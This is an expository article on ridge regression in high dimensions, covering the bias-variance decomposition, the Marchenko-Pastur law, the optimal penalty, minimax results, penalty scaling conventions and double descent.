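# Why ridge regression can keep a fixed prediction error in high dimensions, and how the size of the penalty sets it

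## Ridge regression, prediction error and what it means for the error not to vanish

Ridge regression is a method for fitting a linear predictor when the features are numerous or strongly correlated. It chooses coefficients by least squares with an added penalty on the squared length of the coefficient vector, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced it to statistics under that name in 1970. The same calculation is called Tikhonov regularisation in work on inverse problems and weight decay in machine learning.

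Ridge regression has a good record on problems with more features than samples. As examples, Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, cite document classification, where each word in a dictionary is a feature, and a bioinformatics comparison in which ridge beat both boosting and the lasso (a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero). Ridge does well on such problems without recovering the true coefficients. Its error usually settles at a constant above the noise level, and theorists can calculate that constant.

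### The model and the estimator

Take n training samples. Sample i has a vector of p features, x_i, and a numerical response y_i, and the linear model is

y_i = x_i'b + e_i

Here b is a vector of p unknown coefficients, the prime marks a transpose (so x_i'b is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient), and e_i is noise with mean zero and variance s2, independent of the features. The features have mean zero and covariance matrix C. The squared length of b is r2, and the aspect ratio is g = p/n. The n-by-p matrix X has the feature vectors as its rows, and the vector y contains the responses.

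The ridge coefficients are the vector w that minimises

(1/n) |y − Xw|^2 + L |w|^2

Setting the gradient to zero gives (X'X + nL I) w = X'y, where I is the identity matrix, and so

w = (X'X + nL I)^-1 X'y

L is the penalty. If the squared loss is summed over the samples instead of averaged, the equivalent weight is nL, called the raw penalty. Any positive L makes the matrix invertible, even when p exceeds n and X'X alone has no inverse. As L goes to zero, w approaches the ordinary least-squares solution if p is below n, and the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training responses exactly if p is above n. The second limit is called ridgeless regression.

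Ridge shrinks the least-squares coefficients by different amounts along different eigenvectors of the sample covariance S = X'X/n. Each eigenvector is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue d is the mean square of the training features along that direction. Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by d/(d + L). With L = 0.1, a direction with d = 2 keeps 95% of its coefficient and a direction with d = 0.05 keeps a third.

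### Noise, bias and variance

Prediction error means the mean squared error on a new sample from the same distribution. The noise in the new response is independent of everything in the training set, so the error splits exactly:

prediction error = s2 + (w − b)'C(w − b)

The second term is the excess error. To see what it contains, put y = Xb + e into the closed form:

w − b = −L (S + L I)^-1 b + (S + L I)^-1 X'e/n

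The term with b in it comes from shrinkage and would be there even with noiseless data. The term with e in it is training noise that the fit has absorbed. On averaging over the training noise, the cross term drops out and the excess error becomes bias plus variance, in the form that Cheng and Montanari (2024) give in *Dimension free ridge regression*:

bias = L^2 b'(S + L I)^-1 C (S + L I)^-1 b

variance = (s2/n) tr[C S (S + L I)^-2]

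The symbol tr stands for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and "bias" here is already a squared quantity. Neither formula is an approximation. They hold for any n, any p and any training features. When the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, so that C = I, both turn into sums over the eigenvalues d_j of S, with b_j the component of b along the j-th eigenvector:

bias = sum of L^2 b_j^2 / (d_j + L)^2

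variance = (s2/n) × sum of d_j / (d_j + L)^2

Raising L lowers every term in the variance and raises the terms in the bias. Small eigenvalues make the error of least squares large, because at L = 0 a direction with d_j = 0.01 adds 100 to the variance sum, while a direction with d_j = 1 adds 1. A direction with d_j = 0 adds nothing to the variance, but it adds all of b_j^2 to the bias because the training data contain no information along it. When p exceeds n, there are at least p − n such directions, so the bias remains even as the penalty goes to zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that this happens because the fitted coefficients must lie in the n-dimensional space that the training samples span. When p < n, the excess error of least squares is variance alone and does not depend on b.

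### When the excess error goes to zero

Classical theory holds p fixed and lets n grow. The law of large numbers then brings S to C. For uncorrelated features with unit variance, Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, give the resulting excess error as

(L^2 r2 + s2 p/n) / (1 + L)^2

At L = 0 the excess error is s2 p/n, because least squares estimates each of the p coefficients with a variance of about s2/n. With 20 features, this is about 2% of the noise variance at 1,000 samples and 0.2% at 10,000. A fixed positive L leaves a bias of L^2 r2/(1 + L)^2 however large n becomes, so in this setting L has to shrink as n grows for the error to vanish.

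The number of features can also grow, provided it grows slowly enough. Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava (2026), in *Moment Bounds for Condition Numbers and Singular Values*, studied a model with q responses for each sample, in which the coefficients form a p-by-q matrix B. They took Gaussian features and Gaussian noise, required the eigenvalues of both covariance matrices to stay between two positive constants, and kept the raw penalty nL fixed. For large n, they proved, the expected risk is at most

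K (L^2 |B|^2 + pq/n)

where |B|^2 is the sum of the squared coefficients and K does not depend on n. The risk therefore vanishes when pq/n goes to zero (in the usual shorthand, pq = o(n)) and |B|/n does too. For a single response the first condition is just p = o(n). They defend it by counting: without structure such as sparsity, there are pq free numbers to estimate.

Their risk differs from the excess error defined above in two ways. It adds up the error over all q responses, which is why q appears in the condition; the average error per response would need only p = o(n). It also compares the fitted signal with the true signal at the training points instead of at new ones, which is easier. At the training points, the variance for one response is (s2/n) times the sum of d_j^2/(d_j + L)^2. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so the variance is at most s2 p/n for any features, Gaussian or not.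 The bias there is at most L r2/4, which goes to zero when the raw penalty and r2 are fixed. So for coefficients of bounded length, the conclusion follows from a few lines of algebra. The Gaussian assumption allows larger coefficients, with |B| growing almost as fast as n instead of almost as fast as the square root of n.

The small eigenvalues of S affect the error again at new points, so the distribution of the features matters more there. Sarkar and colleagues constructed a continuous, light-tailed distribution for which the expected inverse of the smallest singular value of X is infinite. With Gaussian features, by contrast, the expected excess error of least squares at new points is exactly s2 p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1, which also goes to zero when p = o(n).

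### The proportional regime

In the proportional regime, p and n both go to infinity while p/n tends to a positive constant g. The condition pq = o(n) then fails even with one response. That condition is sufficient for the error to vanish, so its failure does not prove that the error stays positive, but the Gaussian least-squares formula gives a case where it does. The table shows the excess error in units of s2, once with p fixed at 20 and once with p = n/5.

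| n | p = 20 | p = n/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.250 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.250 |

Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that no estimator has a lower worst-case excess error than least squares, where the worst case is taken over all coefficient vectors, and that this error is at least s2 p/(n − p + 1) for every feature distribution. At p = n/5 the bound also tends to a quarter of the noise variance. But the worst case allows coefficient vectors of any length. When r2 is bounded, ridge with a sensible penalty does better than least squares, sometimes much better. Its error still does not go to zero, and Cheng and Montanari describe consistent estimation (estimation whose error goes to zero) in this regime as "generally impossible".

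The cause is the sample covariance. Each entry of S is within roughly 1/√n of the matching entry of C, but there are p^2 entries, and in some directions in feature space many small discrepancies of the same sign add up. Liao and Mahoney say that S no longer converges to its mean in the spectral norm, meaning that the discrepancy in the worst direction does not shrink. With uncorrelated features and g = 0.2, the eigenvalues of C all equal 1, while those of S spread between about 0.31 and 2.09 at any sample size.

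Collecting more data can still reduce the error, because p is fixed for a given problem and more samples lower g. The proportional regime is a sequence of different problems, each with more features than the last, and theorists use it because its limits tend to describe single data sets well. Cheng and Montanari point out that a data set with n = 1,000 and p = 50 belongs to no sequence, so nobody can check which regime it is in. For least squares on Gaussian features, the choice of regime hardly matters at that size, since the classical formula s2 p/n gives 0.050 s2 and the exact value is 0.053 s2. With p = 500 and the same n, the classical formula gives 0.5 s2, but the exact value is 1.0 s2.

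### Noise, excess error and the accuracy of the formula

Talk of an error that "does not vanish" can run together three quantities that behave quite differently.

The noise variance s2 is the prediction error that remains even if b is known exactly. No predictor using these features can go below it in any regime, so it is unsurprising that prediction error stays above zero. Dobriban and Wager include the noise in their risk, with its variance set to 1, whereas Cheng and Montanari leave it out.

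More data should remove the excess error, and in the classical setting it does. The proportional regime is distinctive because the excess error does not go to zero.

The error on one actual data set can differ from the theoretical formula because the excess error depends on S, so two training sets of the same size from the same distribution give different values. As n and p grow, these values concentrate around a single number, and the gap between the formula and the actual error goes to zero. Cheng and Montanari bound the relative gap at roughly n^-0.99 for the variance and n^-0.49 for the bias, when the eigenvalues of C decay regularly and the penalty neither dominates the fit nor is negligible. At n = 1,000 those powers are about 0.1% and 3%, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constants.

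An error computed from S settles even though S does not, because the error is a single number built from many small contributions that average out. Liao and Mahoney illustrate this with a vector of n independent entries, each with mean zero and variance 1. Its expected squared distance from its mean is n, yet the average of its entries is within about 1/√n of zero. So as n and p are repeatedly doubled together, the measured excess error agrees more and more closely with the formula, and both stay well away from zero.

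### Why the squared coefficient length stays fixed

A limit in which p grows needs a rule for how b grows with it. The usual rule is to hold r2 fixed. Dobriban and Wager do this by drawing the coefficients at random with mean zero and variance r2/p each (with s2 = 1, their alpha squared is r2/s2), so that the expected squared length is r2 for every p. The bias formula then simplifies, on average over the coefficients, to

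bias = L^2 (r2/p) tr[C (S + L I)^-2]

and b drops out except through r2.

The rule is meant to keep the problem equally hard as it grows. With uncorrelated features of unit variance, the signal x'b has variance r2. If each coefficient kept its size while p went to infinity, the signal's variance would go to infinity too, and the noise would stop mattering. If r2 went to zero, predicting zero every time would soon do about as well as any other method. Holding r2 fixed keeps the signal-to-noise ratio constant, but it makes every coefficient small. With r2 = 1 and 10,000 features, a typical coefficient is 0.01.

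Dobriban and Wager acknowledge that their hypothesis of many small independent effects is very strong. It does not hold when a few large coefficients account for the whole signal. In that case, as Cheng and Montanari note, a penalty that favours sparse solutions works better, and the error can go to zero even when p is far larger than n.

With dense coefficients, the prediction error does not vanish. A typical coefficient has size √(r2/p), and when n is well above p, least squares estimates it with a standard error of about √(s2/n). The ratio of the two is √((r2/s2)/g), which does not change as n and p grow together, so the relative error in each estimate does not shrink. At r2 = s2 and g = 0.2, a typical coefficient is a little over twice its standard error, whether there are a thousand samples or a million.

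## The exact limit for uncorrelated features

When the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the excess error settles at a constant that has a closed form. The bias and variance depend on the training features only through the eigenvalues of S and the components of b along its eigenvectors, so the calculation begins with how those eigenvalues behave when p/n stays fixed. The theorems make the slightly stronger assumption that the entries of X are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.

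### Why the eigenvalues do not settle at 1

Every eigenvalue of C equals 1. The mean squared distance of the eigenvalues of S from 1 is tr[(S − I)^2]/p, which is the sum of the squared entries of S − I, divided by p. Each entry of S averages n independent products, so the entries of S − I have mean square 1/n off the diagonal and, for Gaussian features, 2/n on it. Summing these mean squares over all p^2 entries and dividing by p gives (p + 1)/n. With 20 features and 10,000 samples, that is 0.002. With p = n/5, it is about 0.2 at every sample size, so a typical eigenvalue lies about 0.45 away from 1.

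Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the whole limiting distribution of the eigenvalues in 1967. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the range from

lo = (1 − √g)^2 to hi = (1 + √g)^2

and their density at a point x in that range is

√((hi − x)(x − lo)) / (2π g x)

The eigenvalues range from 0.47 to 1.73 at g = 0.1, from 0.09 to 2.91 at g = 0.5, and from 0 to 4 at g = 1. When p exceeds n, p − n eigenvalues are exactly zero, so the law also puts a fraction 1 − 1/g of its mass at zero. At g = 2, half the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 0.17 and 5.83. At g = 10, nine in ten are zero and the rest lie between 4.7 and 17.3.

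The law is the same for Gaussian features as for features that take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, because the limit depends on the distribution of the entries only through their mean and variance. Liao and Mahoney call this universality.

### The excess error as an average over eigenvalues

The bias contains the squared components b_j^2 of the coefficient vector b along the eigenvectors of S. If the coefficients are random with variance r2/p, b_j^2 averages r2/p in every direction. A fixed b gives the same limit when the features are Gaussian, because rotating the features does not change their distribution, so the eigenvectors of S point in random directions relative to b. Hastie and colleagues proved that the limit also holds for a fixed b and non-Gaussian features, as long as the entries have slightly more than four finite moments.

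Putting r2/p in place of b_j^2, and writing s2/n as s2 g/p, turns the sum of bias and variance into

excess error ≈ (1/p) × sum of (r2 L^2 + s2 g d_j) / (d_j + L)^2

This is an average over the eigenvalues of S. As n and p grow, it approaches the same average over the Marchenko–Pastur law F:

excess error → ∫ (r2 L^2 + s2 g x) / (x + L)^2 dF(x)

The best penalty follows from the derivative with respect to L, which is

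2 (r2 L − s2 g) × ∫ x / (x + L)^3 dF(x)

The integral is positive for every L. The derivative is therefore negative while L is below g s2/r2 and positive above it, and the excess error has a single minimum at

L = g s2/r2

The best penalty increases with the noise and the number of features per sample, and decreases as the norm of the coefficient vector grows. It is never zero when there is noise.

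The factor (r2 L − s2 g) does not contain x, so each eigenvalue's contribution is smallest at the same L. The Marchenko–Pastur law therefore affects the size of the error but not which penalty is best. For the same reason, the result holds without taking a limit. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved that with Gaussian features and any fixed b, the error averaged over training sets is smallest at a raw penalty of p s2/r2 for any n and p. Dobriban and Wager showed that with random coefficients the same penalty is also best in the limit for correlated features. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives the best penalty for uncorrelated features under worst-case and average-case criteria, and finds that it agrees with the recommendation of Hastie and colleagues.

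### The smallest error

At the best penalty r2 L equals s2 g, so the numerator in the integral becomes s2 g (x + L) and one factor cancels:

smallest excess error = s2 g M, where M = ∫ 1/(x + L) dF(x)

Random matrix theory knows M as the Stieltjes transform of F, evaluated at −L. A short argument that leaves out one sample at a time is enough to calculate it. Let Q = (S + L I)^-1, so that M is the limit of tr(Q)/p, and let Q_i be the same matrix computed without sample i. Since x_i is independent of Q_i, the number x_i'Q_i x_i/n is close to its average, tr(Q_i)/n, which in turn is close to gM. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of one sample, then yields

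x_i'Q x_i/n ≈ gM / (1 + gM)

Summing the left side over all n samples gives tr(QS), which equals p(1 − LM). The right side sums to n gM/(1 + gM). Dividing both by p leaves

1 − LM = M / (1 + gM)

This is a quadratic equation for M. Now write e for the smallest excess error, so that M = e/(s2 g), and put in L = g s2/r2:

(1 − e/r2)(1 + e/s2) = e/(g s2)

The positive solution is

e = ½ [ r2(1 − 1/g) − s2 + √( (r2(1 − 1/g) − s2)^2 + 4 r2 s2 ) ]

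Dobriban and Wager give this formula for s2 = 1, with the noise variance added. Dicker gives it for the squared error of the coefficients, which equals the excess error when the features are uncorrelated with unit variance.

The table shows the case s2 = r2 = 1, where the best penalty equals p/n. The bias and variance come from the closed forms in Loureiro's lecture notes, *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2025). The last column uses the ridgeless limit of Hastie and colleagues, which is s2 g/(1 − g) for g below 1 and r2(1 − 1/g) + s2/(g − 1) for g above 1.

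| p/n | bias, best penalty | variance, best penalty | excess error, best penalty | excess error, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.171 | 0.618 | unbounded |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.106 | 0.781 | 1.500 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.024 | 0.951 | 1.011 |

Always predicting zero gives an excess error of r2, which is 1 here. Least squares without a penalty is no better than this at two samples per feature (p/n = 0.5), and it is worse at every larger p/n in the table. Ridge with the best penalty always has a lower error than predicting zero, but only by 5% at p/n = 10.

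The unpenalised error is unbounded at p = n because the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law reaches zero. Each eigenvalue x contributes s2 g/x to the variance of least squares, and enough eigenvalues lie near zero to make the average infinite. With a penalty, the contribution is s2 g x/(x + L)^2, which is at most s2 g/(4L). As p increases beyond n, the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again, so the variance of the unpenalised fit falls, while its bias rises towards r2.

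The formula depends on n and p only through their ratio, p/n. A problem with 1,000 samples and 1,000 features has the same limit, 0.618, as one with a million of each.

For a fixed set of features, more samples do help, and the equation for e gives the number needed:

n/p = (r2 − e)(s2 + e) / (r2 e)

With s2 = r2 = 1, reducing the excess error to half the noise variance takes 1.5 samples per feature. Reducing it to a tenth takes 9.9, and reducing it to a hundredth takes about 100.

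The table doesn't show what happens when someone adds features to a model, because it holds r2 fixed and the extra features bring no extra signal. Hastie and colleagues also analyse a response that depends on features outside the model. With uncorrelated features, the missing signal then acts as additional noise. If the model includes a fraction k of a total signal r2, the formula applies with r2 k in place of r2 and s2 + r2(1 − k) in place of s2, and the missing part r2(1 − k) is added to the result. In one of their examples, the missing fraction falls as (1 + g)^-2 as the model grows. With a total signal of 5 and noise variance 1, the best excess error is then 3.46 at g = 0.5, 3.24 at g = 1 and 3.54 at g = 2. In this example, adding features reduces the best excess error up to about p = n, and after that the increase in estimation error outweighs the added signal.

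### Strong and weak signals

Whether a strong enough signal makes the problem easy depends on whether the aspect ratio is below or above 1. Liang and Srebro raised this question in 2010 under the name "regimes of learning", with a conjecture about correlated features, and Dobriban and Wager answered it for ridge regression at the best penalty. The table gives the total prediction error, including noise, for s2 = 1.

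| r2 | p/n = 0.5 | p/n = 1 | p/n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 3.70 | 6.74 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.5 | 52.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100.5 | 5,002 |

When g < 1, the error levels off at 1/(1 − g), the error of least squares, for large r2. The training samples determine every coefficient up to noise, so the error stays bounded however long b is. As r2 grows, the best penalty shrinks towards zero and ridge loses its advantage over least squares.

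Above g = 1 the error grows in proportion to r2. The n training samples span n of the p dimensions. If b has no preferred direction, on average a fraction n/p = 1/g of its squared length lies in that span. Ridge recovers this part when the signal is strong, but the data contain no information about the rest. So at g = 2 the fitted predictor misses half of the signal variance, even with almost no noise.

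At g = 1, the total error is (1 + √(1 + 4 r2))/2, which grows like r, the length of b. The samples span the whole space, but some eigenvalues of S are so close to zero that noise outweighs the signal in the corresponding directions. As r grows, the error goes to infinity, but the share of the signal that the predictor misses goes to zero. Dobriban and Wager call this "a rather unusual risk profile".

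The same growth rates hold for correlated features whose variances stay between two positive constants. When g < 1, the limit itself, 1/(1 − g), is the same for every covariance matrix.

When the signal is weak, the aspect ratio hardly affects the excess error, because the best penalty is very large and the predictions are all close to zero. The excess error is then nearly r2. From the equation for e, ridge recovers a share of about r2/(g s2) of the signal, which is 2% when r2 = 0.01, s2 = 1 and g = 0.5.

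### Whether another method could do better

These results cover only ridge regression, so they don't rule out that ridge uses the data poorly and that a better estimator would drive the error to zero.

One way to test the suspicion is to suppose that the coefficients really are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance r2/p, and that the noise is Gaussian too. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of b after seeing the data (the posterior). Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

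−|y − Xb|^2/(2 s2) − p|b|^2/(2 r2)

Multiplying by −2 s2 turns this into |y − Xb|^2 + (p s2/r2)|b|^2, which is the ridge criterion with raw penalty p s2/r2, or L = g s2/r2. The prior therefore implies the same penalty as the calculus. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. No function of the data has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean, so under this prior no method beats ridge at its best penalty, on average over b and the noise. This holds for any training features, without taking a limit.

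The posterior covariance of b, s2 (X'X + nL I)^-1, also gives the error that remains. Its trace is s2 g tr(Q)/p, which tends to s2 g M, the smallest excess error found above. This error is the uncertainty about b that remains after making full use of the data. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (Popa, Basu and Wells, 2026) uses the same matrix to build prediction intervals for forecasts of dynamical systems.

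The weak point is the Gaussian prior, since nobody draws real coefficients from one. Part of the conclusion survives without it. Keep only the assumption that each component of b has mean zero and variance r2/p, and consider any method that multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each eigenvector of S by some factor h. In a direction with eigenvalue d, the expected squared error is

(1 − h)^2 r2/p + h^2 s2/(n d)

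and the best choice is h = d/(d + g s2/r2), which is exactly the ridge factor. Gradient descent stopped early belongs to this family of methods, with a different curve for h, and so it cannot do better here. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026), in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*, prove a limiting version of this for a fixed b, covering every h that is a continuous function of d. With uncorrelated features, tuned ridge always satisfies their condition for having the smallest error in the family.

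Dicker's theorem goes further, because it allows any estimator and assumes nothing about b except its length. An estimator is minimax over a set of coefficient vectors if no other estimator has a lower worst-case error on that set. Dicker proved that, with Gaussian features and noise, ridge at the best penalty is asymptotically minimax over the sphere of coefficient vectors of length r in p dimensions when p/n tends to a positive constant.

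The proof uses the fact that rotating Gaussian features does not change their distribution. Averaging any estimator over all rotations of the feature space therefore does not raise its worst-case error. The averaged estimator has the same error at every point of the sphere, so its worst-case error equals its average error when b is uniformly distributed on the sphere. This turns the minimax problem into a Bayes problem with a uniform prior. In high dimensions this prior is nearly the Gaussian one, since the squared length of a Gaussian vector with p = 1,000 components is typically within about 4% of its mean. Ridge is the Bayes estimator for the Gaussian prior, and Dicker bounds the gap between its error and the minimax error at order 1/n when p/n stays away from 0, 1 and infinity. For p/n tending to 1, he proves that the gap tends to 0 when r2 is bounded, but gives no rate.

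Mourtada's lower bound allowed coefficient vectors of any length, and least squares was the best possible method in that setting. When the length is known, the minimax error at p = n with r2 = s2 drops from unbounded to 0.618 s2. Users rarely know r2, but they can estimate it by subtracting a known noise variance from the mean square of the responses, which is close to r2 + s2. Dicker shows that ridge with this estimate adds an error of order 1/√n at most, again for p/n away from 1.

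When p exceeds n, an estimator that treats all directions in feature space alike cannot recover any part of b outside the span of the training samples. Treating directions alike means that rotating or reflecting the features does the same to the estimate. Reflecting the space outside the span leaves the data unchanged, so the estimate must also stay unchanged, which is only possible if it has no component there. Dicker gives a lower bound of r2 (p − n)/p on the loss, even without noise. As p/n goes to infinity, this bound approaches r2, and for a fixed length of b no estimator improves on predicting zero in the worst case.

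### What sparse or structured coefficients change

These results show that no method is better than ridge when the user knows only the length of the coefficient vector. When the user knows more, another method can do much better. Suppose n = p = 1,000, s2 = r2 = 1, and only ten coefficients differ from zero. The error of ridge at its best penalty is still about 0.618, because with uncorrelated features it depends on b only through r2. Least squares on the ten relevant features would have an expected excess error of 10/989, or 0.010. A method that must first find those features has a larger error, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of p to the number of nonzero coefficients, but its error is still much smaller than ridge's.

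This is consistent with the minimax theorem. The ten-coefficient vectors lie on Dicker's sphere, but they are not the hardest vectors on it for a method that treats the coordinate axes as special. His proof depends on averaging over rotations, and a rotation turns a sparse vector into a dense one. He notes that as p/n goes to infinity, no estimator improves on the zero predictor over the whole sphere, but that it may be possible to "dramatically out-perform" it when b is sparse.

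The data may contain enough information to find b even when ridge cannot use it, and b need not be sparse for this to happen. Suppose every coefficient is either +√(r2/p) or −√(r2/p), with unknown signs, so that b is fully dense. With Gaussian features and no noise, a single sample would in principle identify all the signs, because no two sign patterns give the same response. Ridge at g = 2 would still miss half the signal. Trying all 2^p patterns is computationally infeasible, so this is not a practical way to estimate b.

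When features are correlated, the signal can lie mostly along the directions in which they vary most, or mostly along the others, which uncorrelated features do not allow. Stark and colleagues give the exact condition for ridge to remain the best shrinkage method. Leaving aside directions in which the features do not vary, the squared length of b must be distributed over the eigenvalues of C in the same proportions as the directions. For example, if a tenth of the directions have variance 5, they must account for a tenth of r2. When the two distributions differ, no penalty lets ridge reach the smallest error possible for a shrinkage method.

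## How the size of the penalty must scale with the data

The best penalty for uncorrelated features, L = g s2/r2, stays constant as n and p grow together. This holds only when the squared loss is averaged over the samples and each feature has variance 1. Some papers and programs sum the loss instead, and many data sets have features on a different scale. The same predictor can then need a penalty a thousand times larger or smaller, so a user who copies a penalty without converting it can get an error far above the minimum.

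### Only the ratio of the penalty to the eigenvalues matters

Ridge keeps a share d/(d + L) of the least-squares coefficient along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue d. This share equals 1/(1 + L/d), so the penalty L affects it only through the ratio L/d.

Multiplying every feature by a number c multiplies S by c^2. If the penalty is multiplied by c^2 as well, the new coefficients are

(c^2 X'X + n c^2 L I)^-1 c X'y = w/c

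and the prediction for a new sample, (cx)'(w/c), is x'w as before. A change of units from metres to centimetres therefore calls for a penalty 10,000 times larger. This works only if all features change by the same factor. Rescaling some features more than others changes which directions ridge shrinks most, and no single value of L can undo that.

The other conversion is between an averaged and a summed loss. Hastie and colleagues, Cheng and Montanari, and Dobriban and Wager average the loss over the samples. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, sum it, so their penalty is the raw penalty nL. The best raw penalty is p s2/r2, so for a fixed set of features it stays the same as more samples arrive, while the best L falls like 1/n. In the proportional regime p grows in step with n, so the best raw penalty does too.

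Many users also normalise each sample to unit length. With p uncorrelated features, each feature then has variance 1/p instead of 1. The eigenvalues of S shrink by the same factor, and the best L becomes s2/n divided by the variance of the signal x'b. Normalising each feature to unit length over the n samples has a similar effect, because it leaves a variance of 1/n. In the proportional regime, the best L is of order 1/n under either normalisation. The table gives the best penalty for 1,000 samples and 1,000 features when the signal and the noise both have variance 1, and all four rows describe the same predictor.

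| Squared loss | Features | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| averaged | variance 1 | 1 |
| summed | variance 1 | 1,000 |
| averaged | samples of unit length | 0.001 |
| summed | samples of unit length | 1 |

A constant L is far too large for samples of unit length. If L = 0.1 and p = 1,000, the equivalent penalty on features of variance 1 is 100, and ridge keeps only about 1% of a typical coefficient. As p grows, the equivalent penalty, 0.1p, grows without limit, so the predictor shrinks to zero and its excess error approaches the variance of the signal.

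### The excess error at p = n

The cost of a wrong penalty is easiest to calculate at p = n. For any L, the limit that Hastie and colleagues give for uncorrelated features is

excess error = r2 L^2 M2 + s2 g (M − L M2)

Here M is the average of 1/(x + L) over the Marchenko–Pastur law, as before, and M2 is the average of 1/(x + L)^2, which equals minus the derivative of M with respect to L. At g = 1, the quadratic equation for M reduces to L M^2 + L M = 1. Write q = √(1 + 4/L). The solution is M = (q − 1)/2, and differentiating it gives M2 = 1/(L^2 q). The excess error is then

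r2/q + s2 (q − 1)^2/(4q)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. With s2 = r2 = 1 they take these values:

| L | bias | variance | excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.171 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.845 | 0.007 | 0.852 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.0001 | 0.981 |

Setting the penalty too small is worse than setting it too large. A penalty ten times too large raises the excess error by 38%, and even an infinite penalty raises it only to r2, the error of predicting zero. A penalty ten times too small doubles the excess error, which grows without bound as L goes to zero. For small L the variance is close to s2/(2√L), so dividing the penalty by 100 multiplies the error by about ten.

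### What a fixed raw penalty does as the problem grows

Now suppose that the raw penalty stays at some number c while n and p = n grow. Then L = c/n, q is close to 2√(n/c), and the formula gives

excess error ≈ (s2/2) × √(n/c)

The error rises with the size of the problem even though the ratio of samples to features stays the same. The table compares a raw penalty of 1 with the best raw penalty, again for s2 = r2 = 1.

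| n = p | L at raw penalty 1 | excess error at raw penalty 1 | excess error at raw penalty n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.57 | 0.618 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 15.3 | 0.618 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 49.5 | 0.618 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 499.5 | 0.618 |

It is easy to leave the raw penalty fixed by mistake as the data grow. The Ridge function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, takes the raw penalty and sets it to 1 by default. Users who tune the penalty on a small pilot study make the same mistake if they keep that value for a larger dataset. A raw penalty of 100 is best at n = p = 100, but at n = p = 10,000 it corresponds to L = 0.01 and gives an error of 4.57 instead of 0.618.

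The formula is a limit for fixed L, so using it with L = c/n needs some support. The finite-sample theorem of Hastie and colleagues covers only penalties above roughly n^(-2/3), and c/n is smaller. But counting eigenvalues gives the same answer. At p = n, the Marchenko–Pastur density near zero is about 1/(π√x), so X'X = nS has about √n/(π√t) eigenvalues per unit of length near a value t. Each adds s2 t/(t + c)^2 to the variance, and integrating over t gives (s2/2)√(n/c). The count is reliable at this scale because the smallest eigenvalue of S is of order 1/n^2, far below c/n, so many eigenvalues lie between the two. With n = 10,000 and c = 1, about 64 eigenvalues of X'X lie below the penalty.

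A fixed raw penalty does less harm away from p = n. The nonzero eigenvalues of S then stay above a positive constant, so L = c/n becomes negligible beside them as n grows, and the error approaches the ridgeless error. With s2 = r2 = 1, the ridgeless error is 2.4 times the error with the best penalty at p/n = 0.5 and 1.9 times at p/n = 2.

### The peak at p = n

The unbounded ridgeless error at p = n is the peak in a pattern called double descent. As the number of samples or features changes, the test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit the training data exactly, then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues simulate this with 500 uncorrelated Gaussian features, r2 = 1 and noise variance 0.25. For this problem, the limiting formulas give the following excess errors.

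| n | no penalty | raw penalty 1 | raw penalty 125 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| 500 | unbounded | 2.69 | 0.39 |
| 625 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without a penalty, increasing the number of samples from 250 to 400 makes the predictions worse. Between 375 and 625 samples, they are worse than always predicting zero.

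Extra data can hurt the ridgeless fit when n < p. When a new sample arrives, the fit must match its response exactly while still matching all the old ones. It can do this only by changing the coefficients along the part of the new feature vector that lies outside the span of the earlier samples. For Gaussian features of unit variance, the squared length of that part averages p − n. With 250 samples and 500 features, it is about 250, and a small change in the coefficients is enough. With 495 samples, it is about 5, so the coefficients must change a lot to match one noisy response, which makes predictions at new points worse.

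Without a penalty, the fitted coefficient vector also becomes long near p = n. Hastie and colleagues state that the squared length of the ridgeless coefficients tends to r2 + s2 g/(1 − g) for g below 1 and to r2/g + s2/(g − 1) for g above 1. With s2 = r2 = 1, this is 2.0 at g = 0.5, 10.0 at g = 0.9, 10.9 at g = 1.1 and 1.5 at g = 2, whereas the true coefficients have squared length 1. Past p = n, the length falls because extra features allow more ways to fit the same responses, so the shortest fit gets shorter.

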